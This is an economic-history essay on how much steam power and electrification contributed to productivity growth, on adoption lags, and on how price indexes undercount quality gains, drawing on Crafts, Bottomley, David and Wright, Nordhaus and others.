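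Many historians had assumed a much larger contribution. Bruland and Smith (2013), in *Assessing the role of steam power in the first industrial revolution*, trace the habit of putting steam at the centre of industrialisation to the Victorian historian Arnold Toynbee. But von Tunzelmann's figures are for 1800, when steam was still rare, so Crafts used growth accounting to follow its effect over the whole of the next century.

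### Growth accounting for one technology

Ordinary growth accounting puts all capital together. Crafts separated steam engines, railways and steamships from the rest, using a method that Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had devised for computers. Steam can then raise labour productivity in two ways:

steam's contribution = s × growth of steam capital per worker + φ × TFP growth in steam power

Here s is the share of national income that goes to owners of steam capital, and φ is the value of steam power's output as a share of GDP. The first term is capital deepening, and the second is the gain from producing the same power with fewer resources. Other capital and other TFP growth account for the rest of the rise in productivity.

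Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the horsepower of stationary steam engines per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and the engines' owners received 2.2 per cent of national income. Capital deepening therefore added 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year, to growth.

Crafts estimated steam's contribution to TFP growth from the cost of power. If the prices of coal, labour and capital stay the same, a horsepower becomes cheaper only when producing it takes less of them. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost a Lancashire mill £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Multiplying the saving of £3.9 by the 9.659 million horsepower in Britain gives £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Over forty years, that is 0.05 percentage points a year, which brings the total for stationary engines to 0.14.

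The TFP part is probably a little too high because, like Fogel's social saving, it holds the quantity fixed. The cost of power fell by 1.7 per cent a year, and spending on it was about 1.9 per cent of GDP in 1910. Multiplying these two figures gives 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.05.

### A small effect before 1830

Crafts made the same calculation for railways and steamships, and for earlier periods:

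| Steam's contribution, percentage points a year | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total | TFP part of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

His 2003 working paper gives lower totals for the last two periods, 0.38 and 0.21, because it left out steamships, which the published 2004 article added. In both versions, steam contributed most in 1850–1870, about a century after Watt's patent.

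Output per worker grew by 0.31 per cent a year in 1800–1830, and steam contributed 0.02 percentage points of that, or about a fifteenth. Steam's contribution peaked at 0.41 points a year around 1860. Because British productivity never grew very fast in the nineteenth century, this was between a fifth and a third of productivity growth at the time, depending on whether one measures output per hour or per worker. That is a large share for a single technology, though Crafts is right that steam never dominated.

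Railways provided most of steam's contribution between 1830 and 1870, and had their main effect much sooner than stationary engines did. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 railway capital was equal to 30 per cent of GDP. Crafts counts the whole railway as steam capital, including track and stations, which pushes his totals for steam upward.

Steam power improved rapidly in 1760–1800, when Watt's engine appeared, but it was too small a part of the economy for the improvement to matter much. TFP in steam power grew by 2.8 per cent a year, not far short of the 3.5 per cent of 1850–1870. Engine owners, however, received only 0.1 per cent of national income.

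Most of the new machinery of the Industrial Revolution did not depend on steam. Von Tunzelmann pointed out that inventors had originally developed all the major advances in textiles for other sources of power. In his 2002 paper, Crafts estimated that cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways together contributed 0.46 percentage points of the 0.78 per cent annual growth in labour productivity between 1780 and 1860. His later estimates put steam's contribution at an average of only about 0.11 points a year over the same period, mostly from railways.

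### Why steam took so long

Kanefsky's figures for horsepower, which Crafts used, show how slowly steam spread:

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Wind horsepower | Steam's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 20,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
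| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

Steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830, when each provided 165,000 horsepower. (The working paper gives 160,000 for each, but its total of 350,000 requires 165,000.) Water power more than doubled between 1760 and 1830 and kept growing until 1870, because a mill with a good river site had little reason to pay for coal. In the United States, steam became the cheaper source of power in most places only in the 1850s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of Britain's steam power.

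Steam was also slow to become cheaper. A horsepower cost a Lancashire mill £20.4 a year in 1800 and the same in 1830. Other prices fell in that time, so steam power became more expensive in real terms. Taken literally, this would mean TFP in steam fell by 0.6 per cent a year. Crafts thought this unlikely and assumed that mill engines did not change. The only improvement he counted was the coal that Cornish engineers saved, worth £84,300 a year by the early 1830s. The annual cost of a horsepower then fell to £13.4 by 1850 and £8.0 by 1870.

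The main reason for the later fall was high-pressure steam. Watt's engines burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while high-pressure engines needed about 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds early in the twentieth. (The working paper mistakenly gives these amounts as coal "per year", which Crafts corrected in the published article.) Most textile mills could not use high pressure profitably until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high-pressure steam after 1850, once physicists had explained why it saved fuel.

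Fuel mattered even more at sea, because a ship had to carry its coal in space that could have held cargo. Early steamships burned 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. By 1870 they burned about 2.5 pounds, but voyages longer than about 3,500 miles were still uneconomic. Steamships could not sail profitably from Britain to the Far East until the 1890s, when they had better engines and lighter steel hulls. They therefore contributed to growth mostly after 1870.

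### Steam and computers

Oliner and Sichel estimated that computer hardware, software and telecommunications equipment contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth in 1974–1990, and 1.79 points in 1996–2001. Steam's contribution in Britain never matched even the earlier figure. Yet many economists at the time were puzzled that computers seemed to have so little effect on productivity. Crafts suggested that the true paradox might be "that so much was expected" of them.

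The comparison somewhat overstates computing's lead over steam, because American statisticians adjusted computer prices for improvements in quality. If a new computer costs the same as last year's but does twice as much, they record a fall in price, which raises the measured growth of both computer capital and TFP. Crafts had no such prices for steam, though counting horsepower instead of engines partly accounts for quality. By comparing American price indexes with British ones, which used traditional methods, he estimated that the adjustment added a little under 0.1 points to capital deepening and about the same to TFP. Without it, the contribution of computing in 1974–1990 would be about 0.5 points a year, only slightly above steam's peak.

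Steam also contributed to growth for much longer than computing. Crafts's annual figures for 1830 to 1910 add up to about 25 percentage points, enough to raise output per worker by 28 per cent. *The Pre-1914 UK Productivity Slowdown* (Crafts and Mills 2019) estimates that computing and telecommunications contributed 1.04 points a year to British growth in 1996–2007 and 0.23 in 2008–2018, or about 15 points in little more than two decades. Computing therefore had a faster effect, but its contribution fell much sooner, to less than steam's in 1870–1910.

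### Did fading steam slow late-Victorian growth?

If a technology can raise growth, growth might slow once the technology has spread everywhere. In 1952 E. H. Phelps-Brown and S. J. Handfield-Jones proposed this explanation for what they called the climacteric, or turning point, of the British economy in the 1890s. On their account, most of the gains from steam had already been made, and electricity was not yet contributing enough to replace them. D. J. Coppock dated the slowdown to the 1870s instead, but also attributed it to the end of the general spread of steam power and iron machinery. A deputy governor of the Bank of England repeated the idea in 2018 when discussing Britain's weak productivity growth.

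Crafts and Mills used new annual data on output and hours worked to test when British productivity growth slowed. Output per hour grew by 2.06 per cent a year in 1856–1873, 1.18 per cent in 1873–1899 and 0.84 per cent in 1899–1913. The large slowdown therefore came in the 1870s, as Coppock had thought. An influential 1982 study had dated it to after 1899, mainly because the study measured output per worker and so missed a fall of about a tenth in working hours between the mid-1850s and the mid-1870s.

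Steam probably did not cause the slowdown in either period. In industry, where the stationary engines were, its contribution to labour productivity growth rose from 0.41 percentage points a year in 1850–1870 to 0.51 in 1870–1910. Steam horsepower more than quadrupled between 1870 and 1907. Older estimates of output by sector also suggest that agriculture and mining accounted for almost 95 per cent of the fall in output-per-worker growth after 1873. Crafts and Mills do not think Coppock's explanation works for either sector.

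Across the whole economy, steam's contribution fell after 1870, from 0.41 to 0.31 points, because the great investment in railways was over. This fall of 0.10 points was about a ninth of the 0.88-point drop in the growth of output per hour. The evidence is weaker for the years after 1899, because the data do not allow separate estimates for parts of 1870–1910, and steam's contribution could have fallen late in the period without this being visible in the average.

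### Growth without steam

Crafts measured how much steam contributed to growth, not how much slower growth would have been without it. If nobody had built railways, investors would have put at least some of the money into something else. Fogel reasoned that this other capital would have earned the same normal return, so only the TFP part should count as the gain from a new technology. By that standard, steam contributed 0.21 points a year at its peak, about half as much. But some factories and mines would not have been worth building without cheap power and transport, so even the full 0.41 points could be too low. Crafts thought many economists would want an answer between the two methods.

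The estimates also leave out spillovers, the gains from steam that other firms received without paying for them. These were probably small before 1850, since neither the canals nor the textile machines had depended on steam, but they may have been larger later. Nathan Rosenberg and Manuel Trajtenberg argued in 2001 that the Corliss engine, an American design with more sophisticated valves, helped manufacturers build larger factories and move closer together. The engine used less fuel and delivered power smoothly and continuously. The first one in Britain dates from 1861. Cheap ocean transport may also have produced spillovers by letting countries specialise more.

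Nobody has reliably estimated these spillovers for Britain. Including them would probably strengthen Crafts's conclusion about the timing of steam's contribution, because the most likely ones came after 1850, but it could change his conclusion about its size. The comparison with computing would remain uncertain, because computing has spillovers too.

### When there was no substitute

The legal and economic historian Sean Bottomley makes the main recent case for steam in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (2024), where he argues that water and wind often could not have replaced it at any price. The engines at London's four main sewage pumping stations had a combined 2,528 horsepower. A good waterwheel of the time gave about 40 horsepower, so the same work would have taken more than sixty wheels, and the small rivers running into the Thames probably had no site suitable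 for even one. In the market town of Bury St Edmunds, advisers ruled out using the river to raise the town's water supply, although the engine that did the job produced only about 8 horsepower.

Steam also let factories stand side by side. Waterwheels had to be spread out along a river, and each used up some of the river's fall. In Ipswich, a fertiliser works with 193 horsepower operated next to an engineering works with 500. In 1841 the town's seventeen windmills had a combined capacity of 116 horsepower, less than a single steam flour mill opened there in 1846.

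This is a strong objection to extending von Tunzelmann's calculation beyond 1800. Matching the steam power of 1800 would have taken fewer than 900 large waterwheels, which is at least imaginable, but matching that of 1907 would have taken about 240,000. Bottomley also raises the objection against Crafts, but it is weaker there because Crafts compared the cost of steam power with its cost in earlier years, so he did not have to assume that a waterwheel could do an engine's work.

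However, Crafts's figures leave out some of steam's benefits, because GDP does not include the value of longer lives. One study that Bottomley cites attributes up to 60 per cent of the fall in English urban death rates between 1861 and 1900 to spending on sanitation, much of which depended on steam pumps.

### A new count of engines

Bottomley also disputes the horsepower figures. Kanefsky's estimate for 1870 relies heavily on returns by factory inspectors, which covered only textile mills until 1860 and still left out flour mills, mines and waterworks in 1870. To check the returns, Bottomley compiled a list of stationary engines in Suffolk from makers' registers, newspapers, directories and tax records. The inspectors had reported 1,792 horsepower in the county in 1870. He found about 3,640 in the industries they were supposed to cover and another 1,540 in other industries. Extending these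 results to the whole United Kingdom raises the estimate of total steam capacity in 1870 from 2.07 million to 3.30 million horsepower.

The national figure is much less certain than the Suffolk figure. Bottomley assumed that inspectors had missed the same proportion of manufacturing power everywhere, but Suffolk was a farming county with no mines and hardly any cotton industry. Inspectors had been visiting textile mills since the 1830s, and Lancashire's large mills were hard to overlook. Bottomley reasonably replies that returns for other counties may have been worse. Suffolk was one of only eight English counties with a complete return, and its inspector was unusually diligent, yet the return listed three silk manufacturers while a directory from the previous year listed fourteen. His count also excludes portable engines, which were common on farms. He suggests from American data that British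 agriculture may have used about 560,000 horsepower in all, though an earlier estimate for 1880 was only 175,000.

Even if Bottomley is right about the whole country, Crafts's results change only moderately. Crafts used an estimate of 1.67 million horsepower in use in 1870. Bottomley's equivalent figure is 2.44 million, 46 per cent higher. Raising the contribution of stationary engines in 1850–1870 by the same proportion increases it from 0.12 to about 0.18 percentage points a year, and steam's total from 0.41 to 0.47.

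The Suffolk list also supports a late date for steam's spread. Bottomley could document only sixteen engines in the county for 1837. From then until 1870, steam power there doubled every six or seven years. This growth began before high-pressure engines were common in industry. Bottomley attributes it to coal becoming cheaper as coastal shipping improved and Ipswich opened a large dock in 1842. Suffolk's coal had been expensive, so steam may have spread earlier in Lancashire and Yorkshire, where no one has yet made a similar count.

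## Why did electrification take forty years to raise productivity?

Electricity spread through American factories faster than steam had spread through British ones, but it too was slow to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in September 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Manufacturing productivity did not accelerate until about 1920.

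The economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had not yet visibly raised productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990), in *The Dynamo & the Computer*, replied that people could have said the same of the dynamo, or electric generator, in 1900. In 1899 electric light had reached only 3 per cent of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. David argued that a general purpose technology brings large gains only once it is in wide use and firms have reorganised their work around it.

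### How a factory got its power

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the steam-powered factories that had to be reorganised. In a typical one, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried power from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and could use between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room or factory stopped.

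The first factories to use electric power in the 1880s changed little. They replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. A single motor in a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way.

In the 1890s some manufacturers adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft that served one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. A workshop could stop its own shaft when it had no work, and group drive typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so this saving reduced total costs by less than 1 per cent. Wengenroth (1993) noted in *How They Won the Market* that electricity could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was already established. It therefore had to do something that steam could not easily do.

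Unit drive, with a separate motor on each machine, met that condition. Without shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and move them when the work changed. Overhead cranes could run where the belts had been. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter and have skylights. Workers could set a machine's speed more precisely, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole department.

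F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His evidence came from early adopters who were keen enough to discuss their motors at engineering meetings, so the typical gain may have been smaller. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, was also expensive to install. Each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand, whereas a motor driving a group of machines had to meet only their average demand, so the individual motors often needed five to seven times the total capacity.

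### The surge of the 1920s

For about three decades before 1919, TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, as David and Wright (1999) reported in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. According to figures in Devine's paper, manufacturing output rose by 64 per cent over that decade, while hours worked fell by 5 per cent and capital grew by only 8 per cent. Total inputs therefore hardly changed, so nearly all the growth in output counts as TFP growth.

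Productivity growth rose even when measured from 1909 rather than from just after the First World War, a starting point that may exaggerate the jump. Output per hour grew by 3.3 per cent a year from 1909 to 1929, compared with 1.4 per cent in the previous twenty years.

The economist Arnold Harberger compared productivity growth to yeast when a common cause raises it everywhere, and to mushrooms when it rises in scattered places for unrelated reasons. David and Wright found the yeast pattern in the 1920s, when productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception, transport equipment, had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade.

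Electric motors' share of factory drive rose from 25 to 53 per cent between 1909 and 1919, and to 78 per cent by 1929. The two increases were similar, but only the second coincided with a productivity surge, so the spread of motors alone does not explain the timing. The difference may lie in how factories used the motors. Devine concluded from engineering debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools that unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War, though nobody collected comprehensive figures.

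Unit drive alone probably did not produce the whole surge. If every factory had adopted it during the 1920s and raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same inputs, annual TFP growth would have been 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points higher, but the actual acceleration was more than 4 points.

David and Wright gave much of the credit to changes in the labour market. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this flow, and new laws in the 1920s ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. Manufacturers were also investing heavily in new factories and copying the assembly line, whose details Henry Ford had made public.

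High wages cannot be the whole explanation either. Simply replacing expensive workers with more equipment would have raised output per hour but lowered output per unit of capital. Instead, output per unit of capital rose by 52 per cent in the 1920s, after falling for decades. Industries where output per unit of capital rose fastest also tended to have the fastest growth in output per hour. David and Wright argued that the new factories and the new labour policies reinforced each other, which is plausible but makes electricity's separate contribution very hard to measure.

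### When does it pay to replace a factory?

David and Wright attributed much of the delay before the 1920s to old factories that still worked. In 1960 the economist W. E. G. Salter stated the general rule that a firm should keep an old plant until the total cost of production in a new one falls below the old plant's operating cost, because the money it spent on the old plant is gone either way. The same reasoning applied to Lancashire mill owners with working low-pressure engines.

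Suppose that two factories make the same product at these costs:

| Cost per unit, in cents | Old factory with shafts | New electric factory |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 50 | 36 |
| Materials, fuel and repairs | 40 | 36 |
| **Operating cost** | **90** | **72** |
| Buildings and machinery | 20 (already spent) | 24 |
| **Total cost** | **110** | **96** |

A firm that needs an additional factory will build the electric one, because 96 cents is less than 110, but a firm that already owns the old factory will keep it, because 90 cents is less than 96. Both decisions are sensible, and average productivity in the industry stays well below that of the best factories.

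Higher wages can change the second decision. If wages rise by 43 per cent and other costs stay the same, the old factory's operating cost and the new factory's total cost both reach about 111.5 cents. Any further rise makes replacement worthwhile. American wages rose by more than that between about 1910 and the early 1920s. In practice the threshold would be somewhat higher, because higher wages also make a factory more expensive to build. Cheaper finance also favours replacement. At the original wages, replacement would pay once the cost of buildings and machinery fell below 18 cents.

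Salter's rule also fits David's observation that expanding industries, which needed new factories anyway, electrified first. At the other extreme, a shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its line shafts in 1962.

### How much of the delay came from old capital?

Devine's figures on power allow a rough test. Multiplying the total horsepower that drove factory machinery by the electric share separates motors from steam engines, water-wheels and other direct drives:

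| Year | Total, million horsepower | Electric motors | Other drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.9 | under 0.5 | about 9.4 |
| 1909 | 18.6 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| 1919 | 29.4 | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 33.7 | 9.5 |

Between 1899 and 1909, manufacturers added about as much non-electric power as electric power. Old capital can explain only part of this. A firm that enlarges an old factory may find it cheaper to extend the shafts, but one that builds a new factory is free to choose its source of power. From 1909 to 1919, as Salter's rule predicts, practically all the net growth was electric, but the total capacity of the older drives hardly fell. In the 1920s, after wages had risen, manufacturers finally retired far more non-electric capacity than they added, reducing it by almost a third.

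Before about 1909, the technology was unfinished. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple, but their speed was hard to vary. Machine tools were still built with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 one engineer was calling for a "complete re-design". Electricity was also hard to buy cheaply in large amounts. In 1909, factories generated their own current for 64 per cent of their motor capacity. Steam turbines and larger networks then lowered the price, and by 1919 factories bought current from utilities for 57 per cent of capacity.

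Knowledge was also scarce. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer thought it was hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions. Some utilities tried to remedy this. In 1905, for example, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them for free.

The farm tractor also spread slowly, even though adopting it did not mean abandoning an existing factory. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri showed in 2014 that a simple economic model with no obstacles to adoption could account for its gradual spread in the United States between 1910 and 1960. Tractors kept improving, and horses, which needed more labour, became uneconomic only when farm wages rose. Changes in prices and quality can therefore produce a long delay on their own, although farmers may also have faced other obstacles.

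Daniel Gross added in 2018 that early tractors could do only some of the work on a farm. They spread quickly where farmers mainly needed ploughing and grain harvesting. Adoption was slow in the country as a whole because maize growers also had to weed between rows of growing plants, and tractors that could do this appeared only in the 1920s.

The best evidence on missing knowledge comes from French cotton spinning. In *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020) collected records of individual plants from around 1800 and the 1840s. Mechanised spinning moved the work from cottages into mills, and nobody in France had much experience of organising a cotton mill. Metalworking and paper-making are useful comparisons because they also adopted new techniques in these decades, but their firms had run centralised plants for centuries.

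Productivity in the average mechanised cotton mill rose by 82 per cent between 1806 and 1840, after the mills had adopted the new machines. Most of this gain came from very unproductive mills closing while better ones opened. In metalworking the increase was 68 per cent, but there, as in paper-making, good and bad plants alike became more productive.

Two findings suggest that the early mills were badly organised as well as badly equipped. The first mills varied almost at random in their number of floors and the shape of their floor plans, but later mills had similar designs. During the early phase, mills that opened later were also more productive, even after Juhász and colleagues allowed for their newer machines. If the main difficulty had been learning to run the machines, the older mills should have had the advantage of experience.

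Sunk investment and missing knowledge probably made each other worse. A mill owner could learn from a rival that his building was the wrong shape, but could not rebuild it cheaply. American manufacturers with multi-storey factories full of shafting were in a similar position, so what engineers learned about layout had its full effect only when firms built new plants. I think the main causes of the delay in America were unfinished technology and expensive power before 1909, and old capital in the decade after that.

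### Did other countries have the same surge?

If electricity caused the American surge, other countries should have gained from it too. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared electricity use per manufacturing worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. In the early 1920s the other four used about as much per worker as the United States had in 1907. Britain's delay had an obvious economic cause, since its manufacturers paid about 50 per cent more for electricity than American manufacturers did in the mid-1930s.

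Electricity use followed a similar path in the three European countries, but productivity did not:

- In Britain, growth in output per worker accelerated in the 1920s and stayed higher in the 1930s.
- In France, it accelerated in the 1920s but stagnated in the 1930s.
- In Germany, it averaged 2.1 per cent a year in 1886–1913 and 2.8 per cent in 1925–38, a difference that could be due to chance.

Japan used less electricity per worker, and its productivity growth also accelerated somewhat between the wars. Britain is the most awkward case for David's argument, because its productivity accelerated in the same decade as America's even though its factories were far behind in adopting electricity. If the gains come only after electricity is in wide use, British productivity should have accelerated later.

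*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) extended the comparison to Britain and Japan. David and Wright thought that British electrification had essentially caught up by the end of the 1930s. Ristuccia and Solomou disagreed, because British factories still used much less electricity per worker. Both descriptions could be accurate, since most factories can have electric motors but use them less.

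Ristuccia and Solomou also compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. The correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22, so differences in one account for about 5 per cent of the differences in the other. The correlation between growth in electricity use and growth in a rough estimate of TFP was 0.39.

This is good evidence that using more electricity does not automatically raise productivity, but weaker evidence against the argument about factory layout. Five years that include a severe depression are too short to capture a slow reorganisation, and electricity use is a poor measure of how well a factory arranges its machines. The German result is also less negative than it looks, because growth did rise by a third and the data are too erratic to tell whether the rise was real. The comparison does rule out the idea that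 every country gets the same surge on a fixed timetable, some decades after adopting the technology.

### Have adoption lags shortened?

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured delays on a much larger scale in 2010, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies arrived faster than older ones. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. The lags behind these averages varied widely, and even without the top and bottom tenth, the longest were about ten times the shortest.

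These lags are estimates from a model, not records of when somebody first used a machine. Comin and Mestieri plotted, for example, each country's telephone lines relative to GDP over time. On a logarithmic scale, the curves have a similar shape, steep at first and then flatter. A curve further to the right means that the country adopted telephones later, and a lower curve means that it uses them less intensively, even long after they arrived.

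Adoption lags have shortened, most of all in countries that used to adopt late. Part of the measured fall may come from the data, since figures that end around 2000 cannot show a fifty-year lag for something invented in 1980. But non-Western countries used the technologies on average only 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones, and this gap is wider for more recent inventions.

Between 1820 and 2000, the ratio of Western to non-Western income per person grew almost fourfold. Comin and Mestieri calculated that differences in how soon countries adopted new technologies and how intensively they used them could account for about three-quarters of this increase. In their calculation, adoption lags mattered mainly in the nineteenth century and intensity of use in the twentieth.

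A short adoption lag does not guarantee an early gain in productivity. Electric motors probably reached American factories in 1883, a year after Edison's power station opened, but productivity did not surge until more than thirty-five years later.

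## Do growth statistics miss the gains from new technology?

Estimates of how much steam or electricity added to growth depend on figures for real output, which can leave out much of the benefit of new and better goods. If the figures left out enough of it, the slow growth after Watt's engine or Edison's power station could partly be an error in the statistics.

Statisticians observe spending and divide it by a price index to find real output. If spending on lamps rises from $100 to $150 and the index records a 50 per cent rise in their price, measured real output does not change. But if the lamps are also better, so that the price for a given quality rose by only 20 per cent, real output is 150/1.2 = $125, and the statistics have missed growth of 25 per cent.

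Price indexes can also miss the gains from entirely new goods. Suppose an hour of light costs 10 cents from candles and 5 cents from an oil lamp, and neither price changes. Households that switch to lamps halve what they pay for light, but an index that tracks candles and later switches to lamps stays flat. According to Bresnahan and Gordon's *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (1996), the US consumer price index worked much like this. When a new item replaced an old one, statisticians priced both in the same month and treated the whole price difference as a difference in quality.

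New goods also entered the index late. Cars joined it in 1935 and video recorders in 1987, about a decade after they began to sell in large numbers. By the time such goods joined, their prices had often fallen by some 80 per cent, according to Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*

### Nordhaus's history of light

In the mid-1990s the Yale economist William Nordhaus set out to measure how wrong a conventional index could be. He chose light because people have always wanted it and its quantity has a natural unit, the lumen. A candle gives about 13 lumens, and a modern bulb almost 100 times as much. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he burned 20 pounds of wood and recorded the firelight with a light meter, then did the same with a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil. He combined such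 measurements with the hours of work each kind of light required.

| Source of light | What 60 hours of work bought, in hours of a modern bulb |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 0.9 |
| Tallow candles | about 10 |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten bulb, 1920 | 5 months |
| Tungsten bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

An hour's work therefore came to buy about 500,000 times as much light. Most of this gain came from better lamps. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives Nordhaus's figures for efficiency, which rose from 0.00235 lumens per watt for a fire to 68.3 for a compact fluorescent bulb, a factor of about 29,000. The remaining factor of about 17 came from an hour's work buying more energy.

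By the same figures, much of the gain in efficiency came after the electric lamp first worked. An early gas lamp gave 0.25 lumens per watt and an electric bulb of 1883 gave 2.6, roughly ten times as much. Later bulbs raised efficiency another 26-fold.

To compare his results with official methods, Nordhaus built a conventional index from the prices of the things people bought to make light. This index rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992, according to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017), while the price of a lumen-hour in current dollars fell to one three-hundredth of its starting level. The conventional index therefore overstated the change in price by a factor of 900 to 1,500, or 3.5 to 3.8 per cent a year.

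### Can lighting stand for other goods?

Few goods have improved as much as lighting, and many, such as raw foodstuffs, have hardly changed. An error in measuring a good's price also matters only in proportion to the good's share of spending. If lighting accounts for 1 per cent of spending, correcting an error of 3.6 per cent a year in its price adds less than 0.04 percentage points to measured growth in real consumption.

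Nordhaus tried to allow for this by sorting all consumer goods into three groups, according to how much technology had changed them, and guessing the error for each. In official figures, American real wages rose 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. Nordhaus's low estimate of the error raised this to 40-fold, and his high estimate to 190-fold.

The economist Charles Hulten tested these results by calculating what they implied about income in 1800. Disposable income per person in the United States was about $17,200 in 1991. If it had risen in line with the official wage figures, it would have been about $1,300 in 1800, at 1991 prices. With Nordhaus's low estimate it would have been $430, and with the high one $90, or 25 cents a day, which is too little to live on. Yet the high estimate requires an average error of only 1.4 per cent a year, so an error that looks plausible over one decade can imply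 impossibly low incomes when extended over two centuries.

The gains from better lighting are hard to measure partly because people put extra light to less and less valuable uses. A household gains far less from a lamp left on in an empty room than a family in 1800 gained from its one candle. *Seven centuries of energy services*, a history of lighting in the United Kingdom, reports that by 2000 light cost less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 price and each person used 6,500 times as much. Together, these figures imply that spending on light per person roughly doubled, while GDP per person rose 15-fold.

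Counting lumens can also understate the benefit. Electric light saved people the work of trimming wicks and cleaning lamps, and gave them evenings to read or entertain. These gains depend on what people can do with the light, which lumens don't measure.

Bresnahan and Gordon suggest a thought experiment that covers more goods, asking whether you would rather spend $1,000 from the Sears mail-order catalogue of 1893 or that of 1993. Official indexes imply that prices rose more than tenfold between the two, but the later catalogue offers many goods that nobody could buy in 1893. Bresnahan and Gordon expect most people to say they would need only three to seven times as much money in 1993 to live equally well, which would imply that the official index overstated inflation by about 0.4 to 1.2 per cent a year. These answers are guesses about preferences, though, and someone from 1893 might miss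 the dance halls and nearby shops that had since disappeared.

### Estimates for the whole economy

For goods with several measurable features, economists often use hedonic prices. They collect the prices and features of many models and estimate statistically how much buyers pay for each feature. If doubling a computer's memory adds $200 to its price, and this year's $1,000 model has twice the memory of last year's $1,000 model, a computer of last year's quality now costs $800, which is 20 per cent less than a year ago.

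Daniel Raff and Manuel Trajtenberg applied this method to early American cars. They found that the price of a car of given quality, relative to other consumer prices, fell by about 5 per cent a year from 1906 to 1940. At that rate, the price had fallen by more than three-quarters before cars entered the official index. The method works poorly for features that are hard to measure, such as how smoothly a car rides, and it can miss much of the value of a good that has no close substitute.

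Jerry Hausman approached new goods differently, by estimating the price at which nobody would buy them. For Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal, he put this at about twice the actual price. He treated the cereal's introduction as a fall from the higher price to the lower one. Assuming that other new cereals were similar, he calculated that the official index might overstate cereal prices by as much as 25 per cent. A sceptic could reply that people mostly eat each new cereal in place of another.

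In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin reported to the US Senate on errors in the consumer price index. It reviewed studies of different kinds of goods, used its own judgement where evidence was thin, and estimated that the index missed quality improvements worth at least 0.5 per cent a year. A later review by Charles Schultze and Christopher Mackie argued for a smaller figure.

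In 2001, Mark Bils and Peter Klenow found a larger error for durable goods. They used American household surveys from 1980 to 1996 to compare what richer and poorer households paid for each of 66 goods. Where the rich paid much more, buyers had more room to move up to better versions as incomes grew. Official prices rose faster for those goods, which suggests that statisticians had counted some of the improvement as inflation. Bils and Klenow estimated that quality rose by 3.7 per cent a year and that official statistics recorded 2.2 percentage points of this as higher prices instead of higher output. Durables are a small part of consumer spending, so the error for the whole index would be much smaller.

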